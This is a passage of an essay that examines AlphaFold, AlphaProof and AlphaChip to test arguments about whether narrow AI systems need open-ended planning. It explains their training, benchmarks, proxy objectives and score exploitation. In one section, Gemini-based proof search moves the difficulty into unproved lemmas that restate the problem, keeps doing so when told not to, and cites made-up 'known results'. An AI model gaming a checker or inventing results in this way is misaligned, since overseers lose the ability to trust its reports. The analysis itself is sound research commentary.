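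Here R<sub>k</sub> and t<sub>k</sub> are the predicted orientation and position of amino acid k, x<sub>i</sub> is the predicted position of atom i, and the primes mark the experimental values. Each half of the difference gives the atom's position relative to amino acid k's position and orientation. The cap c limits how much any one error can count. With a cap of 10 ångströms, for example, errors of 1, 2 and 40 add up to 13 instead of 43. Further terms train the network to fill in hidden entries of the alignment and to estimate its own accuracy at each amino acid, which gives users a confidence score for every part of a structure.

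Experimental structures are scarce, so DeepMind also trained on the network's own predictions, a technique known as self-distillation. The researchers trained a first network, used it to predict structures for about 356,000 sequences, and kept the high-confidence predictions. Then they trained a new network from scratch, drawing 75% of its examples from these predictions and 25% from experiments. They cropped the proteins and thinned out the alignments, which made it hard for the new network to reproduce the first one's predictions.

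AlphaFold 2 trained on 128 TPU cores for about 11 days, which is little hardware compared with AlphaZero's 5,000 TPUs. The network has 93 million adjustable numbers, according to the physicist Michael Nielsen's talk *How is AI impacting science?* (2023). Once trained, it can predict the structure of a protein of 384 amino acids in about a minute on one graphics processor.

### The blind test of 2020

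CASP's main score, the GDT, measures how many of the predicted amino acids are close to their true positions. *Recent Progress of Protein Tertiary Structure Prediction* gives it as the average of the percentages within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms. If 40% of the amino acids are within 1 ångström, 70% within 2, 90% within 4 and all within 8, the score is 75. According to Nielsen, winners through the 2010s typically scored between 30 and 50 on the hardest proteins, those with few known relatives.

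AlphaFold 2 scored 87 on those proteins at CASP14 in 2020. Over all the targets, its median backbone error was 0.96 ångströms, compared with 2.8 for the next best group. Jumper and colleagues reported all-atom errors of 1.5 and 3.5 ångströms. *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction*, written by members of a group that had supplied one of the proteins, quotes the assessor Nick Grishin's reaction before anyone had told him whose predictions they were: "either this group is close to solving the folding problem or they cheated somehow."

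AlphaFold was also accurate outside the contest. Its median error was 1.46 ångströms on 3,144 protein chains that experimenters released after the training data ended and that had no close match in those data. Accuracy drops sharply when the alignment contains fewer than about 30 related sequences. It is also lower for proteins that get their shape mainly from contact with non-identical chains.

The experimental structures used to check AlphaFold's predictions are less exact than the rules of chess, because they are themselves inferred from measurements. Nielsen cites a comparison of 904 human proteins in which AlphaFold's predictions were usually more accurate than structures determined by nuclear magnetic resonance, one of the standard methods.

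In 2024, DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs introduced AlphaFold 3, which predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA, ions and small molecules such as drugs (Abramson, Adler and colleagues, *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3*). It relies less on the alignment and replaces the structure module with a diffusion model. During training, the program shifts atoms at random from their true positions, and the network learns to undo the shift. To make a prediction, it starts with atoms in random places and adjusts their positions in steps. This works for any kind of atom, so the program no longer needs special rules for amino acids.

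In a standard test of fitting small molecules to proteins, AlphaFold 3 came within 2 ångströms of the right position about 81% of the time, compared with 38% for the best earlier result. *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics* (Masters, Mahmoud and Lill, 2025) reports these figures but also finds serious faults in the same models.

### Where the search took place

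AlphaFold outputs only atom positions and confidence scores. Its calculation doesn't include what will happen once somebody reads the predicted structure, such as whether it will lead to a drug or waste a year of a student's work. In this sense, AlphaFold predicts without planning, even within its own domain.

The first AlphaFold, from 2018, searched for the shape of each new protein. *Before and after AlphaFold2* describes how the system's network predicted the distances between amino acids, and a separate procedure then adjusted the protein's shape until it fitted those distances as closely as possible. AlphaFold 2 produces the shape directly, though some of its internal processing still resembles a search, as the long rearrangement of ORF8 shows. It also runs five trained networks on each protein and keeps the answer with the highest confidence. But the candidates are all shapes of one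 molecule, and the program selects for expected accuracy.

Most of the search happened during training, when gradient descent repeatedly adjusted the network's settings to lower the loss, using some 10 million training samples. DeepMind's researchers had also searched for a better design, rebuilding the network almost completely between 2018 and 2020. When they removed components from the final design to see which mattered, they found that many different ones contributed to its accuracy. Evolution had done a kind of search long before, and the alignments record which changes to a protein organisms survived.

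Biologists founded the Protein Data Bank in the 1970s to share the protein structures they had solved, and it held about 170,000 when DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2. At $100,000 each, the 130,000 unique structures would have cost $13 billion to solve, though this estimate is very rough because costs vary so much. The researchers who solved them had to plan in an open-ended way, choosing which proteins were worth studying, raising the money and getting unfamiliar molecules to form crystals.

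DeepMind may not have needed so many structures. Nielsen describes experiments with OpenFold, an open-source near-copy of AlphaFold 2. When its developers retrained it on 10,000 randomly chosen structures, it did about as well as the version trained on the full dataset. With 1,000, it slightly outperformed the 2018 version of AlphaFold. But the developers started with a design already known to work, which DeepMind had to find.

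Defenders of the claim about open-ended planning can fairly point to all this earlier work. The newsletter Transformer calls protein structure one of biology's most tractable problems for AI, because the data were clean, the form of the answer was known and there were established ways to check it. DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, looks for much the same conditions in a problem. But people did the planning that went into AlphaFold, and they didn't have to repeat it for each protein. Both facts support the other side. DeepMind and its partners have since released predictions for more than 200 million proteins without solving any new structures in the laboratory.

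### Has the model learned physics?

AlphaFold predicts a protein's folded shape but does not explain how the chain folds. Its 192 intermediate shapes are steps in a calculation, and its training never compared them with the path a real chain takes. Nielsen notes that AlphaFold's 93 million learned numbers are not a theory in the usual sense, and that nobody yet knows whether a simple set of principles for protein structure lies behind them.

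A single structure also leaves out movement. Proteins flex, and some switch between different folds. Feldman, Brogi and Skolnick (2026), in *Adversarial Sequence Mutations in AlphaFold and ESMFold Reveal Nonphysical Structural Invariance*, tested whether AlphaFold 3 responds to changes that ought to alter a protein's shape. They replaced between 5% and 70% of the amino acids in each of 200 proteins, choosing substitutions likely to wreck the structure, and compared each new prediction with AlphaFold's prediction for the original. With 40% of the amino acids replaced, AlphaFold still predicted the same overall fold, on average, for proteins made of a single chain. With 20% replaced, its average confidence was still above the usual threshold for a trustworthy prediction.

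Feldman and colleagues also tested 15 proteins that experiments have shown to switch folds, altering the regions that trigger the switch. Again, the predictions barely changed. This is the most informative part of the study, because nobody knows the true shape of most of the 200 altered proteins. They suspect that AlphaFold relies heavily on memorized templates, but their data don't fit the simplest version of that idea, because the predictions changed just as little for proteins with no close relative in the training set.

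Masters and colleagues ran a similar test on the places where small molecules attach. ATP, the molecule that cells use to carry energy, sits in a pocket of a protein called CDK2, where positively charged amino acids attract its negative charge and hold it in place. The researchers replaced every amino acid lining the pocket with glycine, the smallest amino acid, which removed nearly everything holding the ATP there. AlphaFold 3 and three similar models still put it in the pocket. The researchers then filled the pocket with bulky phenylalanine, which should have pushed the ATP out completely. Two of the models still put it entirely inside, and some predictions had overlapping atoms.

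When they repeated the test on a standard set of 285 complexes, more than half of the molecules that AlphaFold 3 had originally placed correctly stayed in the same position after the pocket was gone. The models are somewhat sensitive to chemistry, though. As the researchers added methyl groups to a sugar molecule, making it fit its pocket less and less well, AlphaFold 3 gradually moved it out.

Other results suggest that such networks generalize rather well. OpenFold's developers retrained their network without 95% of the broad classes of protein shape, and it still did about as well as the 2018 AlphaFold. *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes* notes that researchers looking for new molecules that attach to a protein found about as many, of about the same quality, with AlphaFold 2 structures as with experimental ones.

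So the network seems to have learned patterns that work well for natural proteins and much less well for deliberately damaged ones. This partly supports Soares, who thought that systems like AlphaFold work by memorizing shallow patterns. Yet those patterns were enough for a task that used to take a laboratory months or years, which is the critics' point. They may not be enough to help people design molecular machines, as Yudkowsky imagined an "AlphaFold 3" doing. The real AlphaFold 3 predicts how given molecules fit together, and a designer of new machines would need those predictions to be reliable for molecules unlike any in nature.

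### Effects on research

Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein looked for AlphaFold's effect on the whole field. By early 2026, biologists were still running expensive experiments even though they could download predictions for free. The number of experimental structures was almost unchanged, and many experimenters were using predictions as a starting point for interpreting their own data. Research on proteins that had no structure before AlphaFold rose by 15 to 40% compared with research on proteins that already had one. Early-stage drug research showed no such shift, though the data are noisy and exclude much of companies' private work.

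In *AI in Science*, Ampudia Vicente and Richardson (2025) followed individual researchers instead. Those who built on AlphaFold 2 submitted 45 to 49% more experimental structures than a comparison group in structural biology, and published 2.5% more papers. The Innovation Growth Lab carried out the study with support from Google DeepMind, and says it kept full control of the methods and the report.

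A large rise among users is hard to reconcile with a flat total unless the users differ from other researchers. Hill and Stein cite work that found highly productive structural biologists were more likely to adopt AlphaFold. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson matched researchers on their earlier records to reduce this problem, but they present their results as associations. The evidence better supports the conclusion that AlphaFold has had more effect on which proteins biologists study than on how many structures they solve.

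### From a structure to a medicine

Most drugs work by attaching to a protein, so chemists can use a protein's structure to see where a molecule might fit. The molecule must also attach tightly, reach the right tissue, avoid harming the rest of the body and help against the disease. No databank covers these properties the way the Protein Data Bank covers structures. As Transformer points out, much of the evidence has to come from living animals and patients, and a trial must run for five years to measure five-year survival.

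Isomorphic Labs is the best example of how long the remaining steps take. Alphabet, Google's parent company, founded it in 2021 to turn this line of research into medicines, with Hassabis in charge. Hassabis first said that drugs designed with its AI would enter clinical trials by the end of 2025. In January 2026 he moved the date to the end of 2026, according to CNA's *Google-backed Isomorphic Labs delays clinical trial timeline*. Later that year, The Pharma Letter's profile *Isomorphic Labs* reported that several drug candidates were in the safety and manufacturing studies that regulators require before a first trial, and that no human had yet taken any of them.

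On 17 November 2026, Isomorphic Labs (2026) announced it had raised another $5 billion. Hassabis said the money would help drive its first programmes "towards clinical trials", so six years after CASP14 the company still had no results from patients. Although that is not slow for a new drug, it shows how much of the work lies outside structure prediction, even for a company with some of the best predictors and $7.7 billion from investors.

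The company's Drug Design Engine goes beyond AlphaFold 3 by estimating how tightly a molecule will bind as well as where. The company reports that the engine is more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 on the proteins and molecules least like the training data. The Pharma Letter cautions that nobody outside the company has replicated these results.

### Predictors inside a larger search

AlphaFold doesn't design proteins, but other programs use it to design them. BindCraft, for example, looks for new proteins that will attach to a chosen target. Roughly, such a program proposes a sequence, has AlphaFold predict its structure, scores the result and changes the sequence to raise the score. This is a real search, with AlphaFold as the checker and amino-acid sequences as the fixed action space.

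It also makes score exploitation possible. AlphaFold was trained to match structures in the Protein Data Bank, mostly of natural proteins, and a design program can produce sequences very different from those. Feldman and colleagues cite cases in which AlphaFold-based design programs produced sequences that looked well folded on the computer but failed to fold or work in the laboratory. If AlphaFold keeps predicting the same shape even as a sequence gets much worse, a search can settle on a sequence that scores well but doesn't fold or work. Biologists catch such failures by making and testing the protein.

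A general model can take over the outer part of this loop. An AI agent built on a language model can read papers, pick a target protein, send a sequence to a structure predictor, read the confidence scores and decide what to try next. Isomorphic Labs is working on a combination of this sort. In its November 2026 announcement, it said that it develops its drug candidates using its simulation models together with its own agents, which "navigate and reason over highly complex biological systems". The announcement doesn't specify which tools the agents can call or which decisions they make without a chemist.

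The actions available to an agent using AlphaFold matter more to the dispute than the accuracy of AlphaFold's predictions. AlphaFold returns atom positions whether a biologist or an agent sends the sequence. An agent that can only submit sequences and rank the results has a fixed action space, much like BindCraft's. If it can also order DNA from a supplier, hire a contract laboratory and write to collaborators, it is searching in the open world with the help of a very good protein model.

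## AlphaProof: searching for proofs that a machine can check

Early in the 2021 conversation with Yudkowsky, almost three years before DeepMind announced AlphaProof, Ngo asked whether Yudkowsky's view of intelligence ruled out an AI that made dramatic progress in mathematics without killing everyone. He imagined training a system only to prove theorems, perhaps with one program setting problems and another solving them. His intuition was that such a system could become far better at mathematics than any human without having goals about the real world.

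Yudkowsky replied that there is "very very little which my model of intelligence rules out". He later sketched how such a prover might work, imagining that aliens offered to save the world in return for a machine-readable proof of the ABC conjecture, a famous statement about whole numbers. People could try to build a shallow mind that learned huge numbers of simple proof patterns through self-play and used memory and search to make up for its lack of deep understanding. Yudkowsky called this a "plausible though not certain road".

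He conceded no more than that, saying he wouldn't know how to build a world-saving theorem prover without killing everybody, though he would drop other lines of research to pursue one if proofs alone could save the world. He thought Ngo underestimated how much theorem proving has in common with other kinds of thinking, since people prove theorems with brains that evolved for making hand axes and dealing with other people. He also saw little overlap between proving the ABC conjecture and working out how to make AI safe, which Ngo hoped such systems would help with. Ngo had in mind a more ambitious system that understood mathematics more deeply than humans do.

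AlphaProof resembles Yudkowsky's sketch more than Ngo's. It learns from millions of its own proof attempts and relies on a long search, so Yudkowsky had already allowed for its success.

### How Lean checks a proof

AlphaProof writes its proofs in Lean, a programming language for mathematics that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Lean's users have built Mathlib, a large library of definitions and proved theorems. To prove something new, a user states a goal and applies tactics, small programs that each move the proof forward. After each tactic, Lean displays the proof state, which consists of the facts available so far and the goals that remain.

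A very simple theorem is that if P and Q are both true, then Q and P are both true. In Lean's notation this is `∀ P Q, P ∧ Q → Q ∧ P`, where ∀ means "for all", ∧ means "and" and → means "implies". Four tactics prove it:

| Tactic | Proof state afterwards |
|---|---|
| `intro P Q h` | Known: h, which says that P ∧ Q. Goal: Q ∧ P |
| `constructor` | Known: h. Two goals: Q, and P |
| `exact h.2` | Known: h. One goal: P |
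| `exact h.1` | No goals left |

The first tactic assumes that P ∧ Q holds and names this assumption h. The second splits the goal in two, because a proof of "Q and P" needs a proof of each part. The last two prove Q and P using the second and first halves of h.

As the user applies tactics, Lean builds a single object called a proof term. Here it is a function that takes a proof of P and a proof of Q and returns them in the opposite order. Lean's kernel makes the final check that this function proves the theorem. A user can leave a gap for later by writing `sorry`, which closes any goal but marks the proof as unfinished.

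### Proving as a game for one player

*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes how DeepMind turned this process into a game that a program could learn. The position is the proof state and a move is a tactic. Each tactic subtracts one point, so the shortest proof scores highest. When a goal splits, only the longest branch counts. The proof above has four tactics but scores −3, because each branch consists of `intro`, `constructor` and one `exact`. With Lean's built-in simplifier, the proof takes only two tactics, `intro P Q h` and `simp [h]`, and scores −2.

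AlphaProof's neural network has 3 billion parameters. It takes the proof state as text input, suggests tactics and estimates how many more the proof will need. A tree search then chooses which suggestions to follow, using a version of AlphaZero's rule. When a goal splits into parts, AlphaProof must prove all of them, whereas a chess player needs only one good move. The search gives priority to the part that looks hardest, because proving the others is useless if that one fails. AlphaProof also has no opponent and never has to commit to a step, so it keeps one search tree for the whole attempt and can go back to any point in it.

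AlphaZero selects its moves from a list, but AlphaProof writes its tactics as free text. No list of tactics could be complete, since a tactic can refer to any theorem in Mathlib or introduce a new mathematical object. One example is `let p := minFac (n! + 1)`, which defines p as the smallest prime factor of n! + 1. A proof that there is always a prime larger than n can start with this step, but the prover has to come up with the expression n! + 1.

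The network proposes six tactics at a time, and Lean tries to run each one. The search discards any tactic that produces an error, and if several lead to the same proof state, it keeps one of them. The network proposes more tactics for states that the search visits often, though with DeepMind's settings the second batch of six comes only after about 2,150 visits.

So the checker fixes AlphaProof's action space. The network can write any text, but the text changes the proof state only if Lean accepts it as a tactic. A request for a hint, for example, would produce an error message. A fixed action space can still contain endless options and leave room for invention, so a narrow system can work even where people can't write out all the options.

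DeepMind's engineers still had to prevent runaway computations, so they limited how long a tactic could run and how large a number it could produce. To let the search work on one goal at a time, the training environment temporarily treats the other goals as solved, using a hidden axiom that would prove anything. To keep AlphaProof from using that axiom as a shortcut, the engineers require every finished proof to pass a separate check in the standard version of Lean, which includes a test that the proof relies only on Lean's three usual axioms. AlphaProof could then exploit this score only by finding a flaw in Lean itself.

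### Where the training problems came from

AlphaZero could generate all its training games from one opening position, but a prover needs many different statements to prove. People have written far fewer of these in Lean than in ordinary language, so DeepMind's researchers trained a version of Gemini, Google's general language model, to translate problems into Lean. It turned about 1 million problems into about 80 million Lean statements, writing multiple versions of each. The translation took about 100,000 TPU-days, more than the 80,000 then used to train AlphaProof on the results.

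AlphaZero started from nothing, but AlphaProof's network first learned from a large body of computer code and mathematical text, then from about 300,000 examples of tactics in proofs that people had written for Mathlib. After that it learned by trial and error. A scheduling program picked a statement and chose at random, with equal probability, whether AlphaProof would try to prove or disprove it. The network trained on the successful proofs and disproofs but not on the failures.

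The scheduler favoured statements that AlphaProof solved on some attempts but not others. According to Hubert and colleagues' supplement, the budget for an attempt started at 250 simulations and grew by 17% for each recent failure, up to 16,000. The designers wrote this rule to give AlphaProof more computing power on hard problems, but AlphaProof had no tactic for requesting more itself.

For the hardest problems, AlphaProof continues to train after it has been given the problem. Gemini writes variants of the target problem, such as special cases, generalizations and possible intermediate results. Further rounds build on the promising variants until there are hundreds of thousands, and AlphaProof then trains on these and the target together. A student stuck on a claim about all whole numbers might similarly try the even ones first, but AlphaProof has to discover which variants are useful.

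Hubert and colleagues tested AlphaProof on past problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for secondary-school students. They left out geometry, which Mathlib did not cover well enough.

| Computing per problem | All subjects | Algebra | Number theory | Combinatorics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 TPU-minutes of search | 33.2% | 44.8% | 38.6% | 11.2% |
| 12 TPU-hours of search | 43.7% | 53.1% | 61.3% | 13.5% |
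| 50 TPU-days, with variants | 53.9% | 67.9% | 70.3% | 17.6% |
| 500 TPU-days, with variants | 58.3% | 72.6% | 75.7% | 20.3% |

The last row uses 360,000 times as much computing as the first but solves less than twice as many problems. AlphaProof remained weak throughout at combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement. Among Olympiad problems, the translator also made the most mistakes in combinatorics, so AlphaProof may have had poorer exercises to learn from.

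### The 2024 Olympiad

In July 2024, DeepMind tried AlphaProof on that year's six Olympiad problems. It solved two algebra problems and one number theory problem, including the contest's hardest problem, which only five students had solved. AlphaGeometry 2, a separate DeepMind system, solved the geometry problem. Neither system solved the two combinatorics problems.

Timothy Gowers, a Fields medalist, and Joseph Myers, who chaired the committee that selected the problems, marked the proofs. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) reports that the combined system scored 28 out of 42, one point short of a gold medal, which 58 of the 609 contestants won.

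AlphaProof had much more time than the students, who get two sessions of four and a half hours. It spent two to three days on each problem it solved, training on variants of that problem across many chips. Experts translated the problems into Lean by hand before it began. Some problems asked for an answer as well as a proof, for example "find all functions that satisfy this equation". AlphaProof can only work on a definite statement, so the researchers had Gemini propose hundreds of possible answers. AlphaProof quickly disproved most of the wrong ones, then worked on the rest.

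The level of the result matters more to the dispute about planning than the long computing time. AlphaProof performed like a very good student, whereas Ngo had asked about a prover far beyond human ability. Still, AlphaProof showed that a program can solve problems known for needing original ideas by searching only among proof steps. Its intermediate aims were lemmas and subgoals, which exist only in the proof.

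### Right proofs of the wrong statement

Lean guarantees that a proof establishes the Lean statement, but not that the statement means what the mathematician had in mind. The formal statement is in this sense a proxy objective, because a prover can prove the statement without answering the mathematician's question.

Errors of this kind are easy to make. In Lean, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 is 0. The statement that (a − b) + b = a for all natural numbers is therefore false, since (3 − 5) + 5 is 5. Trying to disprove the statement reveals this at once. A translation that mistakenly makes a problem too easy can result in a suspiciously quick proof. DeepMind's researchers used AlphaProof's quick proofs and disproofs as one of several filters on translations. Even so, in their tests before the Olympiad, the translator correctly translated only 60% of 50 typical Olympiad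 problems.

Mistranslations did little harm during training, because AlphaProof could still practise by trying to prove or disprove the mistranslated problem. They matter much more when somebody wants the answer to the original problem. Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, found several such errors while testing AlphaProof Nexus, a DeepMind system in which Gemini writes Lean proofs and can call on AlphaProof. Two of the open problems they tested, from a collection that goes back to the mathematician Paul Erdős, involved the "density" of a set, which is roughly the share of all whole numbers that belong to it. For some sets this share never approaches a single value as one counts higher, so mathematicians use an upper or a lower density instead. The system found proofs using the simplest reading of "density", and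 people realized that the problems needed a more careful one. It then solved the corrected versions too.

In another case, the system solved a problem from a list by the mathematician Ben Green for real-valued functions. Green told the researchers that he had meant complex-valued functions. No check in Lean could have revealed this, because both versions are valid mathematics. A numerical search later found a possible counterexample to the version he intended, and the system proved that the counterexample was correct.

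Requiring extra proofs can catch some translation errors. When Tsoukalas and colleagues had Gemini translate 492 open questions from the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS), they required the system first to prove that each formal definition produced the first few terms of its sequence. A definition that gave 1, 2, 4, 7 when the encyclopedia lists 1, 2, 4, 8 would fail. People still reviewed the results by hand, and they accepted 44 as proofs of correctly translated questions that had been open.

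Reviewers also look for statements that miss the point in subtler ways. *OpenFrontiers* (2026), a collection of open problems with Lean versions, left out Vaught's conjecture, a problem in logic about how many different countable structures can satisfy a theory.

The reviewers at *OpenFrontiers* noticed that the version they received follows trivially from the continuum hypothesis, an assumption about the sizes of infinite sets that mathematicians can neither prove nor refute from the usual axioms.

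Tsoukalas and colleagues also found a weakness closer to score exploitation. Lean only accepts or rejects a proof, which gives a search little guidance while the proof is incomplete. They therefore had a cheaper version of Gemini rank the unfinished proofs by how plausible, clear and novel they seemed. On problems that the system failed to solve, many of the top-ranked attempts had moved the whole difficulty into one unproved lemma that restated the problem. The system kept doing this even when told not to. Other attempts relied on "known results" that Gemini had made up. These attempts ranked highly without getting closer to a proof, but none could pass as a solution while it still contained a `sorry`.

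### General models take over

AlphaProof was never entirely narrow. In 2024, Gemini, a general model, translated the training problems, guessed answers and wrote variants, while a specialized network searched for proofs. General models have since taken over much of the search as well.

At the 2025 Olympiad, general language models worked on the problems in ordinary language, without translating them into Lean. According to the blog post *AlphaProof at the IMO*, Google's Gemini Deep Think reached a gold-medal score and OpenAI's system did about as well. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) reports that Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic that combines a search for Lean proofs with informal reasoning, also achieved gold-medal performance.

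The same survey of provers gives results for the 2025 Putnam competition, a difficult contest for undergraduates. Seed-Prover 1.5, a model trained to use Lean, solved 11 of the 12 problems. Numina-Lean-Agent solved all 12, and *Turing Agent* (2026) describes it as a general coding agent with Lean and a few tools for finding theorems.

Tsoukalas and colleagues made the most direct comparison. Their full system combined Gemini with AlphaProof and an evolutionary search modelled on AlphaEvolve, another DeepMind system. They ran it on 353 open Erdős problems with Lean statements, and it solved nine for a few hundred dollars each. Two of the nine had been open for 56 years.

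Problem 125 shows how the parts work together. It concerns the numbers that need only the digits 0 and 1 in base 3 (0, 1, 3, 4, 9, 10 and so on) and those that need only 0 and 1 in base 4 (0, 1, 4, 5, 16, 17 and so on). The question is whether all the sums of one number from each set make up a positive share of the whole numbers, in the sense of lower density. In a run the researchers describe, Gemini answered no and drafted a proof with four unproved parts. AlphaProof proved three of them in ten minutes. Gemini then broke the fourth into smaller lemmas, one of which says that some powers of 3 and 4 lie relatively close together, as 243 and 256 do. AlphaProof proved the rest in under three minutes.

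The researchers then removed AlphaProof and the evolutionary search to see what each contributed. In the simplest version, Gemini edits a Lean file, reads the error messages and tries again, leaving notes in the file at the end of each round for the next one. This version solved all nine problems, while AlphaProof by itself solved none. On two of the problems, including problem 125, the full system cost a half to a fifth as much as the simplest version, but on most of the others the simplest version cost less.

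That last result counts less against AlphaProof than it seems to, because the researchers ran it with tree search only, without the training on variants that it had used to solve the Olympiad problems. They also compared the systems only on problems that the full system had already solved, so nobody knows whether the simple loop would have found proofs that the full system missed. But that choice favoured the full system, which makes the simple loop's nine out of nine more impressive. Smaller versions of Gemini in the same loop solved nothing, so the strength of the general model evidently mattered a great deal. Tsoukalas and colleagues see a shift from specialized systems to simple loops, and expect the full system's remaining advantage to shrink.

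General models can also find a proof without Lean and use Lean only to check it afterward. *LeanMarathon* (2026) recounts the history of Erdős problem 1051, which asks when a certain infinite sum must be irrational. Aletheia, an agent built on Gemini Deep Think, solved the main case on its own, and mathematicians then wrote a paper that extended the result. Another set of AI agents later confirmed the paper's proof by turning it into 8,513 lines of Lean.

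Proofs in ordinary language need human judges, as the second round of First Proof showed in June 2026. Ten researchers each supplied a problem they had solved but not published, so no model could have seen the solution in its training data. Four systems worked on the problems without help, and 30 mathematicians checked the answers. *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (Castelvecchi, 2026) reports that the best system solved six of the ten. That system, from ETH Zurich, used a panel of three general chatbots to review ChatGPT's answers.

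Three of the ten problems were not solved by any system. Lauren Williams, one of the organizers, thought these tended to be further from the existing literature. Several systems solved another problem by adapting a published proof of a similar result, in places copying its wording line by line without citing it. Only publicly available models could take the test, which excluded Aletheia and the full version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos, so six out of ten was not the limit of what AI could do at the time.

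Two months later, Emiel Lorist and Felix Schwenninger announced a proof of Crouzeix's conjecture, a well-known problem about matrices. By their account, reported in *From Solvers to Research* (2026), they explored strategies with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Pro, which supplied an important lead, and developed, checked and wrote the final proof themselves.

### What the shift implies

For critics of the claim about planning, the kind of solver may matter less than the kind of task. A proof consists of mathematical steps whether AlphaProof or Gemini produces it, and proving a harder theorem doesn't obviously require money or influence. The simple loop in AlphaProof Nexus can change only the marked parts of a Lean file, and a separate program checks that the loop has not altered the theorem. The loop's model was trained on very broad data, but the loop's actions are almost as limited as AlphaProof's.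 Research mathematics has turned out to be possible within those limits, at least for some problems that had been open for decades.

A model that can also write software and hold a conversation now proves theorems that AlphaProof's search alone could not, which fits Yudkowsky's argument about patterns that work across many problems. If the easiest way to get a better prover is to improve a general model, people may not build the safe, single-purpose prover Ngo imagined, even if it is possible.

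Cost is a less dramatic explanation. Companies had already trained general models for other reasons and could apply them to mathematics with little extra effort. AlphaProof needed about 180,000 TPU-days of its own for translation and training, which Hubert and colleagues admit is probably beyond most academic groups. The comparison therefore shows that general models are good enough for these problems, and perhaps more convenient, but not that a specialized prover with the same investment would have failed.

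The reply about formalization still partly holds. Tsoukalas and colleagues had the most success in fields where Mathlib is well developed and problems break easily into parts, and 344 of their 353 Erdős problems remained unsolved. Hubert and colleagues point out that contest problems use a fixed set of concepts, while research often has to add new ones. Lean can check whether a proof using a new definition is valid, but not whether the definition was worth making.

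Once a general model does the proving, its limits depend on the tools that people connect to it. AlphaProof has learned to write only tactics, so it would have little use for a web browser, while a general model could use one immediately. *OEIS Open* (2026) gives its agent the same kind of task as AlphaProof Nexus, to prove or disprove conjectures about integer sequences in Lean. But the agent works through a command line, where it can write and run its own programs, and it can check its remaining time and computing budget. Lean still checks whether the proof is correct, but the agent can also act outside Lean while it looks for one.

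## Chip floorplanning: a disputed result on an engineering task

Lean can quickly check whether a program's proof is correct, but engineers seldom have a checker this good. They can often test a design properly, but the test may take days, and a program that learns by trial and error needs thousands of results. Google researchers faced this problem when they trained a program, later named AlphaChip, to arrange the parts of computer chips. They reported that within hours it produced layouts that matched or beat ones that had taken people months, but other chip specialists dispute this.

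A chip consists of dozens of blocks, each with its own job, such as controlling memory. A block may contain a few hundred macros, which are large components such as memory arrays, and millions of standard cells, the small logic gates that do the computing. Floorplanning means deciding where to put them all. Signals need less time and power to travel along short wires, so connected components should be close together. But if too many wires have to cross the same small area, they won't fit.

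*A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* (Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues, 2021) describes how people do this work. An engineer places the components, waits up to 72 hours for commercial design software to evaluate the layout, and tries again, often for months. The engineer can also ask the colleagues who wrote the circuit's code to change it so the block is easier to lay out.

### One macro at a time

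Before AlphaChip starts, a commercial tool turns the circuit's code into a netlist, which describes the components and their connections. Engineers have already set the size of the block and the positions of its inputs and outputs. Another program groups the millions of standard cells into a few thousand clusters.

AlphaChip treats the result as a graph, with macros and clusters as points and their connections as lines. Its neural network represents each point with numbers, starting from basic facts such as its type and size. It then updates the numbers for each line using those of the two points it joins, and the numbers for each point using the average of its lines. After several rounds, the numbers for a macro also reflect the components it connects to.

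The program divides the block into a grid of at most 128 by 128 cells, and about 30 by 30 on average. It places the macros from largest to smallest. At each step, the network gives every cell a probability. The program rules out cells where the macro would overlap another or make the area too dense, then picks one of the rest at random according to the probabilities. Mirhoseini and colleagues considered letting the network choose the order too, but decided this would make the problem much harder.

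Once all the macros are in place, a simpler procedure places the clusters by treating the wires as springs that pull connected parts together. Only then does AlphaChip receive a reward:

R = −W − λC − γD

W is the estimated wire length, C is congestion and D is density. People choose the weights λ and γ, which determine how much congestion and density count. The program estimates the length of a connection by drawing a rectangle around all its endpoints and adding the width to the height. If the endpoints lie in columns 2 to 5 and rows 3 to 9, the rectangle is 4 cells by 7 and the estimate is 11. Congestion is an average over the most congested tenth of the grid.

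This reward is a proxy for Google's actual objective, which is a finished layout that the commercial software rates well on power, timing and area. But the network needs tens of thousands of examples to learn from, and running 10,000 evaluations of 72 hours each in sequence would take about 82 years. Mirhoseini and colleagues therefore wanted a reward that a computer could calculate in a few milliseconds.

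AlphaChip also applies what it learns on some blocks to new ones. The researchers first trained the part of the network that processes the graph by having it predict the rewards of 10,000 layouts. They then pre-trained AlphaChip for 48 hours on 20 blocks from Google's TPUs, and trained it for up to six hours on each new block.

In training, AlphaChip learned to leave enough room for the standard cells, which are placed later. In one TPU block, it arranged the macros in a ring around them. Keeping that space free is a subgoal within the task, like controlling the centre in chess.

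Conventional commercial software then places the standard cells around AlphaChip's macros. For one TPU, Google adjusted the design further with an older search method and sent it to an outside company, which did the detailed wiring and laid out the network that carries the clock signal.

### A vast space can still be closed

Mirhoseini and colleagues compare the size of the problem with that of Go. There are 1,000! (1,000 × 999 × … × 1) ways to place 1,000 clusters on a grid of 1,000 cells, which is more than 10<sup>2,500</sup>. Their figure for Go is 10<sup>360</sup>.

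The comparison is loose because the figure for Go matches the usual estimate of the number of possible games (about 250 choices on each of 150 turns), while the figure for chips counts finished layouts. AlphaChip's network also places only the macros, which number far fewer than 1,000. Still, 133 macros on a 30 by 30 grid could have up to about 10<sup>388</sup> arrangements, so the number for even a modest block is in the same range as the figure for Go.

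Each of AlphaChip's 10<sup>388</sup> possible arrangements puts the same components in the same rectangle. A finer grid would add many more arrangements but no new kind of action, so the search would still be closed. A human engineer considers far fewer layouts, but her search is open even if she tries only ten things, because she can also ask whoever wrote the circuit's code to change it, an action that no cell of the grid represents. We can therefore infer very little from the size of a search space about whether it contains instrumental strategies.

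### Google's results

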